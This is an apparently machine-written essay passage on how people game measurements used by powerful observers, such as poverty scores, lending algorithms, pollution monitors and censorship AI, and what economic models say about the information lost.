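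Asking about more things doesn't necessarily solve this. Björkegren and his co-authors cite research by Niehaus and others, which found that adding poverty indicators can worsen the targeting of benefits when the officials who apply the rules are corruptible, because a more complicated rule is harder for others to check. A break in the scores shows that someone has altered many of them, but it doesn't show which families with a score of 49 should have that score.

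### Phones in Nairobi

Researchers in Colombia had to infer what people would have recorded if the score had not mattered, but an experiment in Kenya measured this directly. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) gave 1,557 people in Nairobi an app that logged how they used their phones, including when they called or sent messages. The app worked like existing lending apps, which use phone activity to predict whether someone will repay a loan. About 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan of this kind at the time.

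In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment however they used their phones, so the researchers could observe their normal behaviour. In others, they could earn a few shillings for each extra call or text. Finally, the researchers offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income or another characteristic, such as intelligence. Some participants knew only which characteristic the app was predicting. Others also received the formula and a calculator that showed how much they could earn by changing their phone use.

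The standard formula for income paid about 0.6 shillings more for each call and 0.4 less for each text sent, because people with high incomes had made more calls and sent fewer texts in the normal weeks. Sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer, so anyone who cut back to earn the money was gaming the formula.

The researchers predicted these reactions with a simple model:

observed behaviour = normal behaviour + reward per action ÷ cost of changing the behaviour

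The model assumes that the first change to a behavior is easy and that each further change is harder. The researchers estimated that the difficulty rises at a rate of 0.035 for texts and 0.48 for calls, so the income formula should make a typical person send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395 ÷ 0.035) but make only about one more call (0.625 ÷ 0.48). In general, people found it easier to change what they sent than what they received, and easier to change a simple count than a complicated pattern such as how much their call times varied.

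Participants differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, and those at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as those at the 10th. A low number of texts could therefore mean that someone had a high income, or only that they were good at following instructions. If everyone had sent exactly 11 fewer texts, the researchers could have corrected the formula by adding a constant, just as a constant response doesn't change the ranking of Aldham and Brayford.

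The formulas became less accurate when people knew them. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing what the formula paid each person with what it should have paid given that person's true characteristics, then calculating a typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Formula | Typical error when secret | Typical error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
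| Adjusted for expected gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23%. The adjusted formula gave less weight to behaviours that people could easily change, and its error when disclosed was only 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard formula. These figures are averages over several characteristics and are not very precise. The 2023 version of the paper gave 17% and 6% instead. For income alone, the differences in calls and texts could have been due to chance, so it is unclear whether people changed their behaviour at all.

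The app was also poor at guessing people's circumstances to begin with. The phone records explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so participants had little accuracy to reduce. A formula that started with a stronger connection to income might lose more. On the other hand, the researchers' model had predicted that the standard formula's error would reach $7.78 once people knew the formula, far above the actual error. Perhaps participants didn't think a few dollars were worth changing how they used their phones for a week. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) explains that everyone received at least a small payment and nobody could earn more than the maximum, which also limited what was at stake.

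Two findings bear on Campbell's first law. In weeks when a single behaviour was rewarded, people changed it roughly in proportion to the reward, although they responded less to penalties. This is experimental support for "the more" in Campbell's law, at least over a range of a few dollars. When participants knew the formula, about three quarters of the measured changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 38.5% when it was secret. Without the formula, people who wanted to look rich often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

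Keeping a formula secret protects it only until somebody works it out. Björkegren and colleagues mention a fraudster who spent several months studying a lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day. Lenders commonly respond to such losses by retraining their formula on people's latest behaviour. In the researchers' simulations, about four rounds of retraining did almost as well as anticipating the gaming, but further rounds made the formula worse. The formula for predicting intelligence eventually did worse than if it had never been retrained, because each correction gave people something new to imitate.

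### The air on days when nobody measures it

Participants in Nairobi could change only their own data, but factories and local governments can change a whole city's without touching the monitors.

The US Environmental Protection Agency enforces national limits on air pollution, but state and local agencies do most of the measuring. Many of their monitors run only one day in six. The schedule is public, so a factory can find out which days to pollute less. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data and found that the air was significantly worse on the other five days.

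A weekly pattern can't easily explain the gap, because a schedule of every sixth day covers each day of the week equally often over time. Zou attributes the gap to a temporary fall in pollution on monitored days, which was largest when pollution was high and a city was most at risk of breaking the rules. Staff on a hospital ward reacted to an auditor in much the same way, but the reaction to pollution monitoring was also larger when more was at stake.

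Suppose a city's pollution level is 10 on the 15% of days when it is monitored and 12 on the rest. The official average is 10, but the true average is 11.7. If the legal limit is 11, the city passes on accurate readings even though its true average is over the limit.

Responsibility is harder to assign. Murez (2021), in a news article about the research, blames companies and, in some cases, government agencies. The American Economic Association notes in its summary that the places with the largest gaps tend to have a lot of mining or wood-product manufacturing, which suggests that some plants adjust their work to the monitoring schedule. Zou also found that cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which he takes as a sign that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. Warnings can persuade people to drive less, so they could lower the readings even if no factory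 changed its operations.

State governments have a motive and an opportunity to make their air look cleaner than it is. If their pollution readings are too high, they may have to require expensive cuts in emissions. In many states, the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts air quality, so it knows when a bad day is coming. A monitor can typically miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings in each three-month period, and federal regulators ignore the missing days. An agency could therefore let a monitor miss the most polluted days. The opportunity alone doesn't prove that any agency has done this, but the rules would make it hard to notice.

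### When the target works

The air Americans breathe really is cleaner on monitored days, and people with asthma benefit whatever the factories' motives. Monitoring every day might make the improvement permanent.

Targets can improve people's lives when the easiest way to raise the score is to do what the score is supposed to measure. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania that Björkegren and colleagues cite, people listed qualifying for a bigger loan among their five main reasons for saving money in their mobile accounts. Some of them may have briefly borrowed the money instead of saving it. But those who did save are better prepared for an emergency, even though they did it to get a better score from a lending algorithm. An exam can have the same effect if pupils study the subject to pass it.

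Texarkana shows how an evaluator might tell learning from coaching. Suppose scores rise by 20 points on the test that determines the contractors' pay. The evaluator then gives the same children an equally difficult test on the same subject, using questions the contractors have never seen, and those scores rise by only 4 points. If scores at similar schools haven't changed, about 4 points of the gain are learning and the other 16 come from knowing the questions. The line between learning and coaching still depends on what people think the test is for. Campbell reports that educators were still arguing about whether it was acceptable to practise on similar questions from other tests.

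The other studies also compared the official figure with something that the people involved had no reason, or no opportunity, to change. For air pollution, this was satellite data. In Kenya, it was what people had told the researchers about themselves at enrolment, before any money depended on it. Colombia had no second measurement of each family's poverty, so the evidence came from the distribution of the scores and the date when officials learned the formula.

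Welfare is harder to measure, because satellites can't record how content people are. Suicide rates are a possible substitute. Budget decisions based on them are unlikely to affect whether people kill themselves, but they could affect the recorded rates, because officials decide which deaths were suicides. If a town had promised to halve its suicides, its coroner might record some of them as accidents. Campbell thought sociologists who studied how officials produce such figures had good reason to be sceptical of them.

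Changing when the survey is run may be more useful. Suppose a mayor's budget depends on a life satisfaction survey every May, and scores rise by half a point after he takes office. He might have improved the town, or he might be lifting residents' mood with a free festival each April. A researcher could ask a random sample of residents the same question in October, without warning the mayor or reporting the result to whoever sets his budget. If the score is half a point lower in October, and other towns show no seasonal drop, the festival is the likelier explanation. If the score is just as high, residents are probably more satisfied, unless they have become used to giving the answer that helps the town.

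## Why would the evidence get worse as the observer gains power?

The evidence gets worse when people have more to gain by shaping their records and some are much more ready to do it than others. The observer then can't tell whether a good record comes from a good life or from shaping the record. Two pairs of economists have modeled versions of this argument mathematically, and both find that an observer can sometimes learn more by using its power less. Their assumptions don't always hold, though. In Brazil, scores on a national exam became a better guide to students' results at university when admission depended on the scores.

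### A model of manipulation

The simpler model comes from Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. A person's record, x, is

x = η + mβγ

- η (eta) is the natural record, which is what x would be if nothing depended on it.
- β (beta) is how strongly the observer's decisions follow the record. At 0 the observer ignores it, and at 1 it treats each recorded point as a real one.
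- γ (gamma) is the person's readiness to manipulate, which can include skill, willingness to cheat and how much she wants the reward.
- m is how easily people in general can manipulate the record.

The equation follows from a calculation each person makes. Every point she adds to her record benefits her by β, but each further point is harder to add than the last. She stops when the effort of adding another point would outweigh the benefit, which happens at mβγ.

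The observer's power affects m as well as β. Frankel and Kartik point out that m can also represent shared stakes, because doubling what people stand to gain has the same effect as making the record twice as easy to change.

Suppose a child-protection service scores how well parents are coping and supervises them less closely if they score higher. Anna's natural score is 6, and she can't bring herself to pretend, so her γ is 0. Ben's natural score is 4 and his γ is 3. If m is 1, their records depend on how closely the service follows the score:

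| Weight on the score (β) | Anna's record | Ben's record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 |

When the service follows the score fully, it supervises Anna more closely than Ben, although Ben is the one struggling. If Anna's γ were also 3, the service could subtract 3 from both records, as with any constant distortion. The service loses information because γ differs between people and the score doesn't show how much of each record is pretence.

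### How much the observer loses

Now suppose the service has thousands of parents on its books. Their natural scores and their readiness to manipulate are unrelated, and both have a variance of 1. The service wants to treat each parent according to the natural score, and it already corrects for the average amount of manipulation. The average squared error in its decisions is then

error = (1 − β)² + m²β⁴

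The first term is the error from responding too weakly to real differences between parents. The second is the error from responding to differences in how much they pretend. The second term grows quickly with β because a higher β makes people manipulate more and makes the service respond more strongly to the result.

If m is 1, the error is 1 when the service ignores the scores, because it treats everybody as average, and also 1 when it follows them fully. A service that designed its rule using honest data and never revised it would therefore do no better than one with no data.

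A more careful service would check new scores collected under the rule, find that a recorded point now represents only half a real one, and lower β to 0.5. People would then manipulate less, and the next batch of scores would justify raising β to 0.8. After more rounds, β would settle at about 0.68, where the scores people produce under the rule make a recorded point represent about 0.68 of a real one. The error is then about 0.32, and the record's informativeness, the share of the variation in natural scores that it explains, is 68%.

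### Why using less of the data helps

The service can reduce the error further, to 0.29, by holding β at about 0.59. This is counterintuitive because the service is deliberately giving its evidence less weight than the evidence warrants.

When β is at its settled value of 0.68, the service makes the best possible use of its scores, so the whole error of 0.32 comes from pretence. At 0.59, people pretend less, and that part of the error falls to 0.26. The service now responds too weakly to the scores, but this adds only 0.03. The ratio is even better for a small reduction. Lowering β by 0.01 from 0.68 removes about 16 times as much error as it adds, because a slight change to a rule that is already at its best does very little harm.

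The service would find it hard to keep β at 0.59. At that value the scores are less distorted, so a statistician would correctly advise raising β to 0.74. If the service agreed, the manipulation would start again. If parents expected it to agree, they would never have stopped. The lower value is also hard to defend politically, because an official who gave a bad score less weight than it deserved will be blamed if a child is hurt.

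Power can make it easier for an observer to underuse the data deliberately. In a competitive market, a bank that did this with credit records would lose money to banks that didn't, so Frankel and Kartik expect lenders to end up near the settled value. A single large authority has no rivals, so it can underuse its data without losing out to them. A very small user of the data has less need to underuse it, since nobody is likely to change their behaviour for one lender among hundreds.

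The same reasoning suggests relying less on whatever is easiest to fake. Frankel and Kartik would have credit scores depend relatively more on how long someone has been borrowing and less on how much of her credit she is using this month, if her credit use is easier to change. The adjusted formula in the Kenyan phone experiment did something similar.

An observer that cares about people's welfare has another reason to put less weight on what it observes, because manipulating the evidence takes effort. Parents who spend their evenings rehearsing for a home visit would be better off using that time for something else. But if the effort is useful in itself, the observer may want to put more weight on the evidence. For example, a hospital that wants nurses to wash their hands may prefer to give its audits more weight, even if they become a worse guide to which nurses are conscientious.

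### What happens as the stakes rise

Suppose the service also gains control over parents' housing and benefits, which triples what they have at stake. With m at 3, the settled informativeness falls from about 68% to about 40%. Frankel and Kartik's formula also gives results for other levels of m and for the other two ways of using the scores. Each cell shows the squared error, with the informativeness in brackets.

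| Stakes (m) | Follows the record fully | Re-estimates until β settles | Commits to the best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (50%) | 0.32 (68%) | 0.29 (74%) |
| 3 | 9.00 (10%) | 0.60 (40%) | 0.56 (50%) |
| 10 | 100.00 (1%) | 0.80 (20%) | 0.77 (28%) |

An observer that gains power but keeps trusting its old rule does far worse than one that ignores the record. An observer that adapts its rule never does worse than if it ignored the record, because it relies on the record less as the record deteriorates. This also slows the deterioration, since people have less reason to manipulate a record that has less influence. After a tenfold rise in the stakes, the record still explains a fifth of the variation. The extreme case, in which everybody records an 8 whatever their life is like, may therefore be a long way off for an observer that keeps checking its rule.

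It also gets harder for the observer to adapt its rule. When m is 3, β has to approach its settled value of 0.40 gradually. If the observer completely refitted the rule after every round, and people fully adjusted each time, β would end up swinging between about 0.13 and 0.87.

These figures assume that readiness to manipulate is unrelated to people's true condition, which is probably wrong for welfare. A soldier in good health has no symptoms to hide, so the people who improve their records most are often those doing worst. If η and γ have a correlation of −0.5, the settled informativeness at m = 1 is only 47%. If the correlation is +0.5, it is 85%, because manipulation then mostly exaggerates existing differences.

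It matters what the observer rewards. Suppose a high score indicates great need and brings help. The ranking of people by need may stay fairly accurate if the neediest exaggerate most, but it won't if well-educated people with moderate problems are the best at filling in the forms.

Informativeness can also fall because the observer succeeds in helping people. Suppose it helps the worst-off parents enough to halve the spread of natural scores, while everyone's readiness to manipulate stays the same. At m = 1, the settled informativeness falls from 68% to 50%. The observer makes smaller mistakes about each person because people are now more alike, but a larger share of the remaining difference between two records comes from manipulation.

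Thresholds create a different problem, because people manipulate only as far as they need to. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026) models sellers who can inflate their customer ratings. When no rating earns a special reward, a higher rating always means the seller is more likely to be good, even after buyers allow for some cheating. When sellers get a large bonus for reaching 4.8, a seller rated 4.8 has only a 32% chance of being good, compared with 52% for a seller rated 4.7. The 4.7 is more believable because no cheat would stop just short of the bonus, but hardly any sellers stay at 4.7, so buyers rarely see that rating.

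Those percentages were calculated from one set of assumptions, not measured in a real market. But the reasoning would also apply to a service that stopped supervising parents as soon as they scored 8, and such a service might have more reason to believe a score of 7 than a score of 8.

### When fear rises for everyone at once

Individual differences in γ average out in a large group. A government that only wanted to know how a whole population was doing, rather than judge individuals, might therefore avoid the problem by subtracting the average amount of manipulation, provided it knew what that was.

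*Image versus Information* (Ali and Bénabou, 2020) models a well-meaning authority that doesn't know how much a public good, such as a park, is worth to people. To decide how much to spend on it, the authority looks at how much people contribute. It can also make each person's contribution visible to the neighbours at no cost, which makes people give more.

People contribute because they are generous, because they think the park is worth having, and because they care what the neighbours think. If the average contribution rises, the authority has to work out whether people value the park more or have become more anxious about their reputations. It also has some information of its own. The weight it can give to people's behaviour when it combines the two sources is

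weight = ρ²σ_P² ÷ (ρ²σ_P² + x²ξ²σ_μ²)

The letters x and ρ have new meanings here:

- x is how visible each person's contribution is to fellow citizens.
- ρ (rho) is how far people act on their own impression of the park's value, from 0 to 1, and not on what everybody already believed.
- σ_P² is how uncertain the authority still is about that value after using its own information.
- ξ (xi) is how much an extra unit of contribution improves someone's image.
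- σ_μ² is how uncertain the authority is about the population's average concern for image.

If everything except x equals 1, the weight is 1 ÷ (1 + x²). It is 0.8 when x is 0.5, 0.5 when x is 1, and 0.2 when x is 2. People contribute the most of the three levels when x is 2, but the authority should then base only a fifth of its estimate on what they do.

A larger population doesn't help, because averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose contributions vary between individuals with a standard deviation of 2, for reasons unrelated to the park, and an unknown shift in the average concern for image typically moves everyone's contribution by 1. The average is then typically off by 1.02 with 100 people and by 1.00 with a million.

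Ali and Bénabou conclude that even an entirely benevolent authority should leave people some privacy. It should make people's behavior less visible than it would if it knew how much they cared about their image, and less visible still if its own information is poor. So an observer that relies heavily on watching people has the most to lose by making them self-conscious.

The observer loses information when it can't predict how people will react. Ali and Bénabou think tax officials can estimate responses to fines more easily than responses to a published list of tax evaders, because public shaming might produce anything from mild embarrassment to a mob. In their model, if a payment raises everyone's contribution by the same known amount, the authority learns just as much as before. Frankel and Kartik would expect a payment to do more damage to the evidence because they assume that people respond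 to it differently from one another. Which assumption fits better probably depends on whether the observer wants to compare individuals or follow a national average.

This authority differs importantly from a surveillance-fed optimiser. Ali and Bénabou study what citizens know about each other, and deliberately leave out authoritarian governments and companies that exploit personal data. At least in the basic version of their model, the authority never rewards or punishes anybody for an individual contribution. To apply the formula to a central observer, we have to replace concern about the neighbours with fear of the observer, and visibility in the street with how much of people's behaviour the observer takes into account.

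This goes beyond their result, but the extension is reasonable if fear changes across a whole population by amounts nobody can measure. News of a crackdown could have that effect, and the government would then not know how much of a fall in complaints was due to fear.

Ali and Bénabou also note an exception. When people all behave in much the same way, more visibility can separate them and make the average more informative. For example, if nearly everyone gives nothing when nobody can see, a little publicity might show how much they value the park.

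### When higher stakes improve the evidence

Information doesn't have to be lost even when everyone manipulates. Suppose parents with a natural score of 4 always push it to 6, those with a 5 push it to 8, and those with a 6 push it to 10. The service can then infer that an 8 is really a 5. Economists have long known that this can happen when people differ in only one way and those who are better off find each extra point easier to add. Frankel and Kartik agree that underusing the data would gain nothing in that case. Their result depends on people differing in a second way, as Anna and Ben did.

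The best evidence against a general rule comes from Brazil. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compared similar students who took the same standardised test, which was used only to hold schools to account for some students but decided admission to the country's top universities for others. An earlier draft explains that universities adopted the exam at different times, so the stakes depended on where students lived and when they finished school. The study could therefore compare changes in places where the stakes rose with changes over the same period in places where they didn't.

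When the stakes were high, the gap between rich and poor students' scores widened, as it would if wealthier families were paying for test preparation. But the scores also became more informative about how students did at university, whereas Frankel and Kartik's model might lead us to expect them to become less informative.

One explanation is that whatever helps a student prepare for an exam, such as discipline or a family that can pay for tutors, also helps her at university. Frankel and Kartik allow for this. If m is 1, η and γ are unrelated, and γ accounts for more than about 38% of what the observer wants to know, the best β is higher than the settled one. The observer should then follow the record more closely, because manipulation reveals something it cares about.

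Another possible explanation is that some students don't try hard on a test that doesn't count. Careless answers affect welfare surveys too, so raising the stakes slightly might make people read the questions properly. As the stakes rose, the answers could then become more informative at first and less informative later.

Welfare records are probably less like exams once the stakes are high. A university can reasonably want students who are good at preparing for exams, and a parent who can tidy the house and keep every appointment before an inspection has also shown the service something useful about how he copes. But people who hide their misery are still miserable, so skill at hiding it is of little use to a system meant to relieve unhappiness.

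The Brazilian result also shows that a record can become more accurate and less fair at the same time. A government using test scores to find children who need extra teaching might want to know what poorer children could do with the same preparation as richer ones, and the high-stakes scores could be worse for that purpose.

### When a better measure attracts more gaming

An observer's attempt to make its measure harder to game can backfire. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) finds that the result depends on how scores turn into rewards.

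When a score sets a price, such as a wage or the interest rate on a loan, making the score somewhat more reliable can increase gaming. This happens if most of the variation in the score already came from gaming. People gave the old score little weight, so there was little point in inflating it. They trust the more reliable score more, so the reward for inflating it rises.

In a simplified model, a score is true quality plus g times something that people can fake, and both vary equally between people. A sensible lender trusts the score in proportion to the share of its variation that reflects quality, which is 1 ÷ (1 + g²). Faking one extra point raises the score by g, so it earns g times the lender's trust.

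| Weight of the fakeable part (g) | Lender's trust | Reward for faking one point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.40 |

Reducing g from 3 to 1 makes the score much harder to fake, but faking it is more rewarding than before because the lender now trusts the score five times as much. The temptation to fake falls only as g drops below 1.

The problem doesn't arise when scores decide who gets a fixed number of places. If a counselling service has room for 50 people and takes those with the highest distress scores, the same 50 people get in however much the service trusts the scores. Greater trust doesn't make a place more valuable, and Gans and Kominers find that a cleaner measure always reduces gaming in this case. By contrast, a council that paid each household in proportion to its distress score could see more exaggeration after improving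 its questionnaire.

More gaming doesn't necessarily make the evidence worse overall. In the table, the score is a far better guide to quality when g is 1 than when it is 3, even though people gain more by faking. But an observer that improves its measure may also gain power, as other agencies start to rely on a score they used to ignore.

### Which kinds of power raise the stakes?

Even large rewards and punishments give people a reason to distort the evidence only when they depend on what the observer records about them. A government that gave every citizen $10,000 a year would have enormous influence over people's lives, but nobody would have a reason to change an answer to get the money. If it paid only those who reported a life satisfaction below 4, many people would soon report a 3 to qualify.

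Power over more parts of people's lives has a similar effect to a larger reward. In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), higher stakes make people's actions reveal more about their ability to manipulate and less about their natural behaviour. Showing the same actions to more observers can therefore make the information worse for the original ones. Suppose a doctor asks her patients how much they drink, and her notes then become available to their insurers and to the office that issues driving licences. If all three give the answers equal weight and matter equally to the patients, the stakes triple, and the doctor learns much less about her patients' drinking even though she has changed nothing. In the earlier example, tripling the stakes cut informativeness from 68% to 40%.

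A surveillance-fed optimiser that combined health, work and family records would create this problem within a single system. A low mood score that once led to a conversation with a nurse could now also affect a woman's job and the custody of her children.

People who can't leave have more to lose by displeasing an observer, because they can't replace what the observer takes away. An employee who could easily find another job has less reason to fake enthusiasm than one whose visa depends on her employer. But when people do leave, the observer loses the evidence they could have given.

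Other kinds of power needn't raise the stakes. Faster computers and sharper cameras help an observer collect and analyse records, but they don't by themselves change what a person gains by altering a record. The power to improve things for everybody, by cleaning a river or developing a cheap vaccine, gives nobody a personal reason to perform. My Wellness Check did roughly this when it used anonymous answers to improve conditions across the university.

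Even this protection is incomplete when decisions depend on an average. In a town of 100,000 people, one resident who lowers her answer by a point changes the average by 0.00001 points, so she has almost no reason to lie to help the town's budget. The mayor and any well-organised residents' association still have plenty of reason to distort the result.

The distortion ultimately depends on what people believe the observer might do. The council's survey in the earlier example lost most of its distressed respondents because of a rumour. An observer with no power to take children away could deny such a rumour and probably be believed. An observer that had the power but had promised never to use it would find it harder to convince people, and every parent who doubted the promise would have as much reason to put on an act as if the observer had never made it.

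## Can more data or a better AI see through the performance?

More data can't reveal what people have stopped saying, and a better AI can infer it only with evidence from outside the performance. In a simulation based on ten million Chinese social media posts, censorship software became less accurate as people censored themselves more. Adding more posts of the same kind barely helped, but adding posts from a foreign platform helped a good deal. A pulse or facial expression recorded by a sensor may be harder to fake than a questionnaire answer, but it can mean many things. An observer that keeps retraining its model on people's latest behaviour may only get better at predicting the performance.

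### The dictator's information problem

The more power a ruler has over his subjects, the less he knows about how much they support him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. It resembles the stakes models but came earlier, and it concerns a whole country instead of Anna and Ben.

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, explains the dilemma as a conflict between two aims. Rulers censor to stop their opponents from organising, but they also want to know what frustrates people, because hidden anger can turn a minor protest into a revolution. So some run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up petition systems.

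Censorship is rarely complete, partly for this reason. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) points out that a large authoritarian state may need some uncensored information from institutions it doesn't control. It describes how the Chinese government still uses the internet to learn what people are saying while preventing them from using it to organise. The economists Qin, Strömberg and Wu studied 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and found a surprisingly large number about sensitive political subjects.

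Some researchers expect digital technology to ease the dilemma. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, which reviews this literature, cites Seva Gunitsky's argument that social media give autocrats more accurate information about their population. The historian Yuval Noah Harari went further in 2018, writing that the wish to concentrate all information in one place had been the main handicap of twentieth-century dictatorships, but that AI might make it "their decisive advantage in the 21st century".

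Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in Foreign Affairs that the problem is political, so machine learning is unlikely to solve it. Officials manipulate figures that affect their careers, and a model trained on those figures learns the distortions. They also expected errors to last longer in a dictatorship, where fewer people can safely point them out. Farrell later called these plausibility claims, because the article had no data to test them.

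Machines could solve the part of the problem that comes from officials, though. In Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts says a government might no longer have to rely on human agents with their own interests. Colombia's poverty scores would have been harder to manipulate if no local official had handled them. But households would be no more willing to tell the truth.

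### Ten million posts

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang tested how self-censorship affects the AI that censors use. Purdue University, where Yang teaches political science, announced in 2025 that the American Journal of Political Science would publish the paper.

He needed posts that people had written fairly freely. According to Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, which describes his 2023 draft, he used ten million posts from the start of the pandemic, before the government required companies to censor certain posts about it. He also obtained the model that a Chinese social media company used to score political sensitivity, and used it to work out which of the posts would now be blocked. He then simulated how the data would change if people withheld or falsified the opinions in those posts, and measured how well an AI trained under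 those conditions could identify posts to censor.

The AI became less accurate as repression increased. The drop was larger in a crisis, "when people reveal their true preferences", according to Yang's abstract, which Marginal Revolution reprints in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* According to Farrell, giving the AI more posts from self-censoring users barely improved it. Giving it posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter made it significantly more accurate, but according to Pluralistic it still did far worse than an AI trained on the complete, freer set.

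More data doesn't help an AI recognize complaints that people are too afraid to post. Suppose people have ten equally common ways of complaining about the government, and three become so risky that nobody uses them online. An AI trained on ten million posts recognizes the other seven better than one trained on ten thousand, but neither had any examples of the risky three to learn from. If people lose their fear in a crisis and those three make up half of all complaints, both AIs could miss that half.

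The result depends on how realistic the simulated silence was. If the company's scores also served as the correct answers, an AI could be scored as accurate for repeating the company's mistakes. People who had lived with censorship for years were probably still cautious in early 2020, so even the freer posts may have left things out, which would make the true loss of information larger than the measured one.

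Yang measured the accuracy of censorship, not of judgements about welfare. Pluralistic treats the results as a failure to read the public mood, which goes further than Yang's abstracts do. A system that looks after people's welfare has a harder task than a censor, who must decide whether a post is dangerous. The system must decide how the writer feels, and both happy and unhappy people write cheerful posts. But people have less reason to hide a bad night's sleep than a low opinion of the president, so the system may have more honest material to learn from.

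The Twitter result suggests that an observer can partly correct for self-censorship by reading what people write where they don't expect to be watched. An employer could do the same by reading its employees' posts on an outside forum. But people can adapt there too. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) already advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly and avoid the puns and code words common inside China, so that censors can't collect those expressions and train their AI on them.

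### Could a better model read between the lines?

Yang's first draft dates from 2023, and language models have improved a lot since then. A model trained on uncensored text from around the world might recognise all three missing complaints without examples from Weibo. This is probably the best reason to doubt that his result will last.

Yang thinks that better algorithms and more computing power won't be enough. Most Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so models learn much of their Chinese from censored text. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), he notes that the government-backed encyclopedia Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained models on each encyclopedia and found that the models associated very different adjectives with ideas such as democracy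 and collective action. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) add that the influence also goes the other way, because text from democracies helps autocracies build better tools for repression.

These arguments concern how well a model understands what people write. Even a model that understood all of it would have only the words people chose to send. If an unhappy employee and a contented colleague both answer "Fine, thanks", nothing in their messages distinguishes them.

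A good model could use more than the message itself. It might detect that one of the two used to write long, funny emails and now writes short ones at three in the morning, and infer that this person is likely unhappy. A human friend would draw the same conclusion, but an AI could do it for a million people. So an unhappy person might have to disguise much more than her answer to one question.

But she could use the same technology. A chatbot could rewrite her emails in her old style and send them at nine. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist who appears with Roberts in Truex's interview, makes a similar point about governments. AI helps them sort through information, but it also produces far more information to sort, and she doesn't think anyone knows yet which effect will be larger.

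### Control without knowledge

In September 2025, live microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law recounts that discussion of the subject then surged on Chinese platforms until censors suppressed it. One WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about immortality, but the message vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. The system could delete his joke without any information about how he felt about his life, or even about Xi.

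AI can therefore be very useful to a government that doesn't know what people think. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) examined an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells. They tested whether disguised keywords disrupted it and how it responded to calls for collective action and other political threats. They found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors, and concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, which helps with other kinds of control.

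*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI has a deeper weakness because any system that flags people as dangerous needs a threshold. A low threshold flags many innocent people, who may become angry, while a high one misses real opponents. The problem is worst when opponents are rare. In the paper's example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will catch most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people.

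Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, but better accuracy can. At 99.99%, the system would flag only about 100 innocent people. A smaller share of alerts would also be false if the system looked for unhappiness, which is much more common than rebellion. If 100,000 of the million people are distressed, a system with 99% accuracy finds 99,000 of them and wrongly flags 9,000 others, so about 92% of its alerts are correct. Rare outcomes such as suicide would still produce mostly false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian have a stronger argument when they say that people will adapt to the system, and its accuracy after that matters more than any of these percentages.

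Officials can also corrupt an automated record. During the pandemic, an app gave Chinese residents a green, yellow or red health code that determined whether they could travel. After a scandal at a few rural banks in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from traveling to protest. Anyone who used those codes as health data would have wrongly inferred an outbreak among the banks' depositors.

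Other assessments give AI more credit. In *AI-tocracy* (2021), David Yang and his colleagues studied Chinese government contracts for facial recognition and found that local unrest led governments to buy more of it, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) says that surveillance has made it significantly harder for dissidents to organise anonymously, above all in Xinjiang, where the authorities combine biometric data, phone tracking and automated risk scores to monitor Uyghurs. *Democracy in an Age of Networked Control*, a July 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy, says modern autocracies have tools that can monitor and shape behaviour at scale and in real time.

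Carrozza and colleagues also report that public dissent in China has kept rising, according to the China Dissent Monitor. They acknowledge that there might have been even more dissent without the surveillance. People still get angry about unpaid wages and polluted water when they can't post about them.

This success at control doesn't show that the government understands its citizens better. A camera that identifies a protester doesn't reveal why he is protesting, and if he stays at home next time, the government loses a sign that something is wrong. A system designed to raise welfare could mistake control for understanding more easily than a dictator would, because it might count the quieter streets as an improvement.

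### Signals that people can't easily fake

Another way to avoid the performance is to stop relying on what people say. In 1966, Eugene Webb, Donald Campbell and two colleagues published *Unobtrusive Measures*, a book about evidence people leave behind without knowing anyone will study it. One example is museum floor tiles, which wear out fastest in front of the most popular exhibits. Visitors who don't know the wear is being measured have no reason to change where they walk.

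This works only while nothing depends on how worn the tiles are. If the museum gave more money to exhibits whose tiles were most worn, a curator could send every school party past his own exhibit. Keeping the measure secret would protect it only for a while, as it did with the lenders' formulas.

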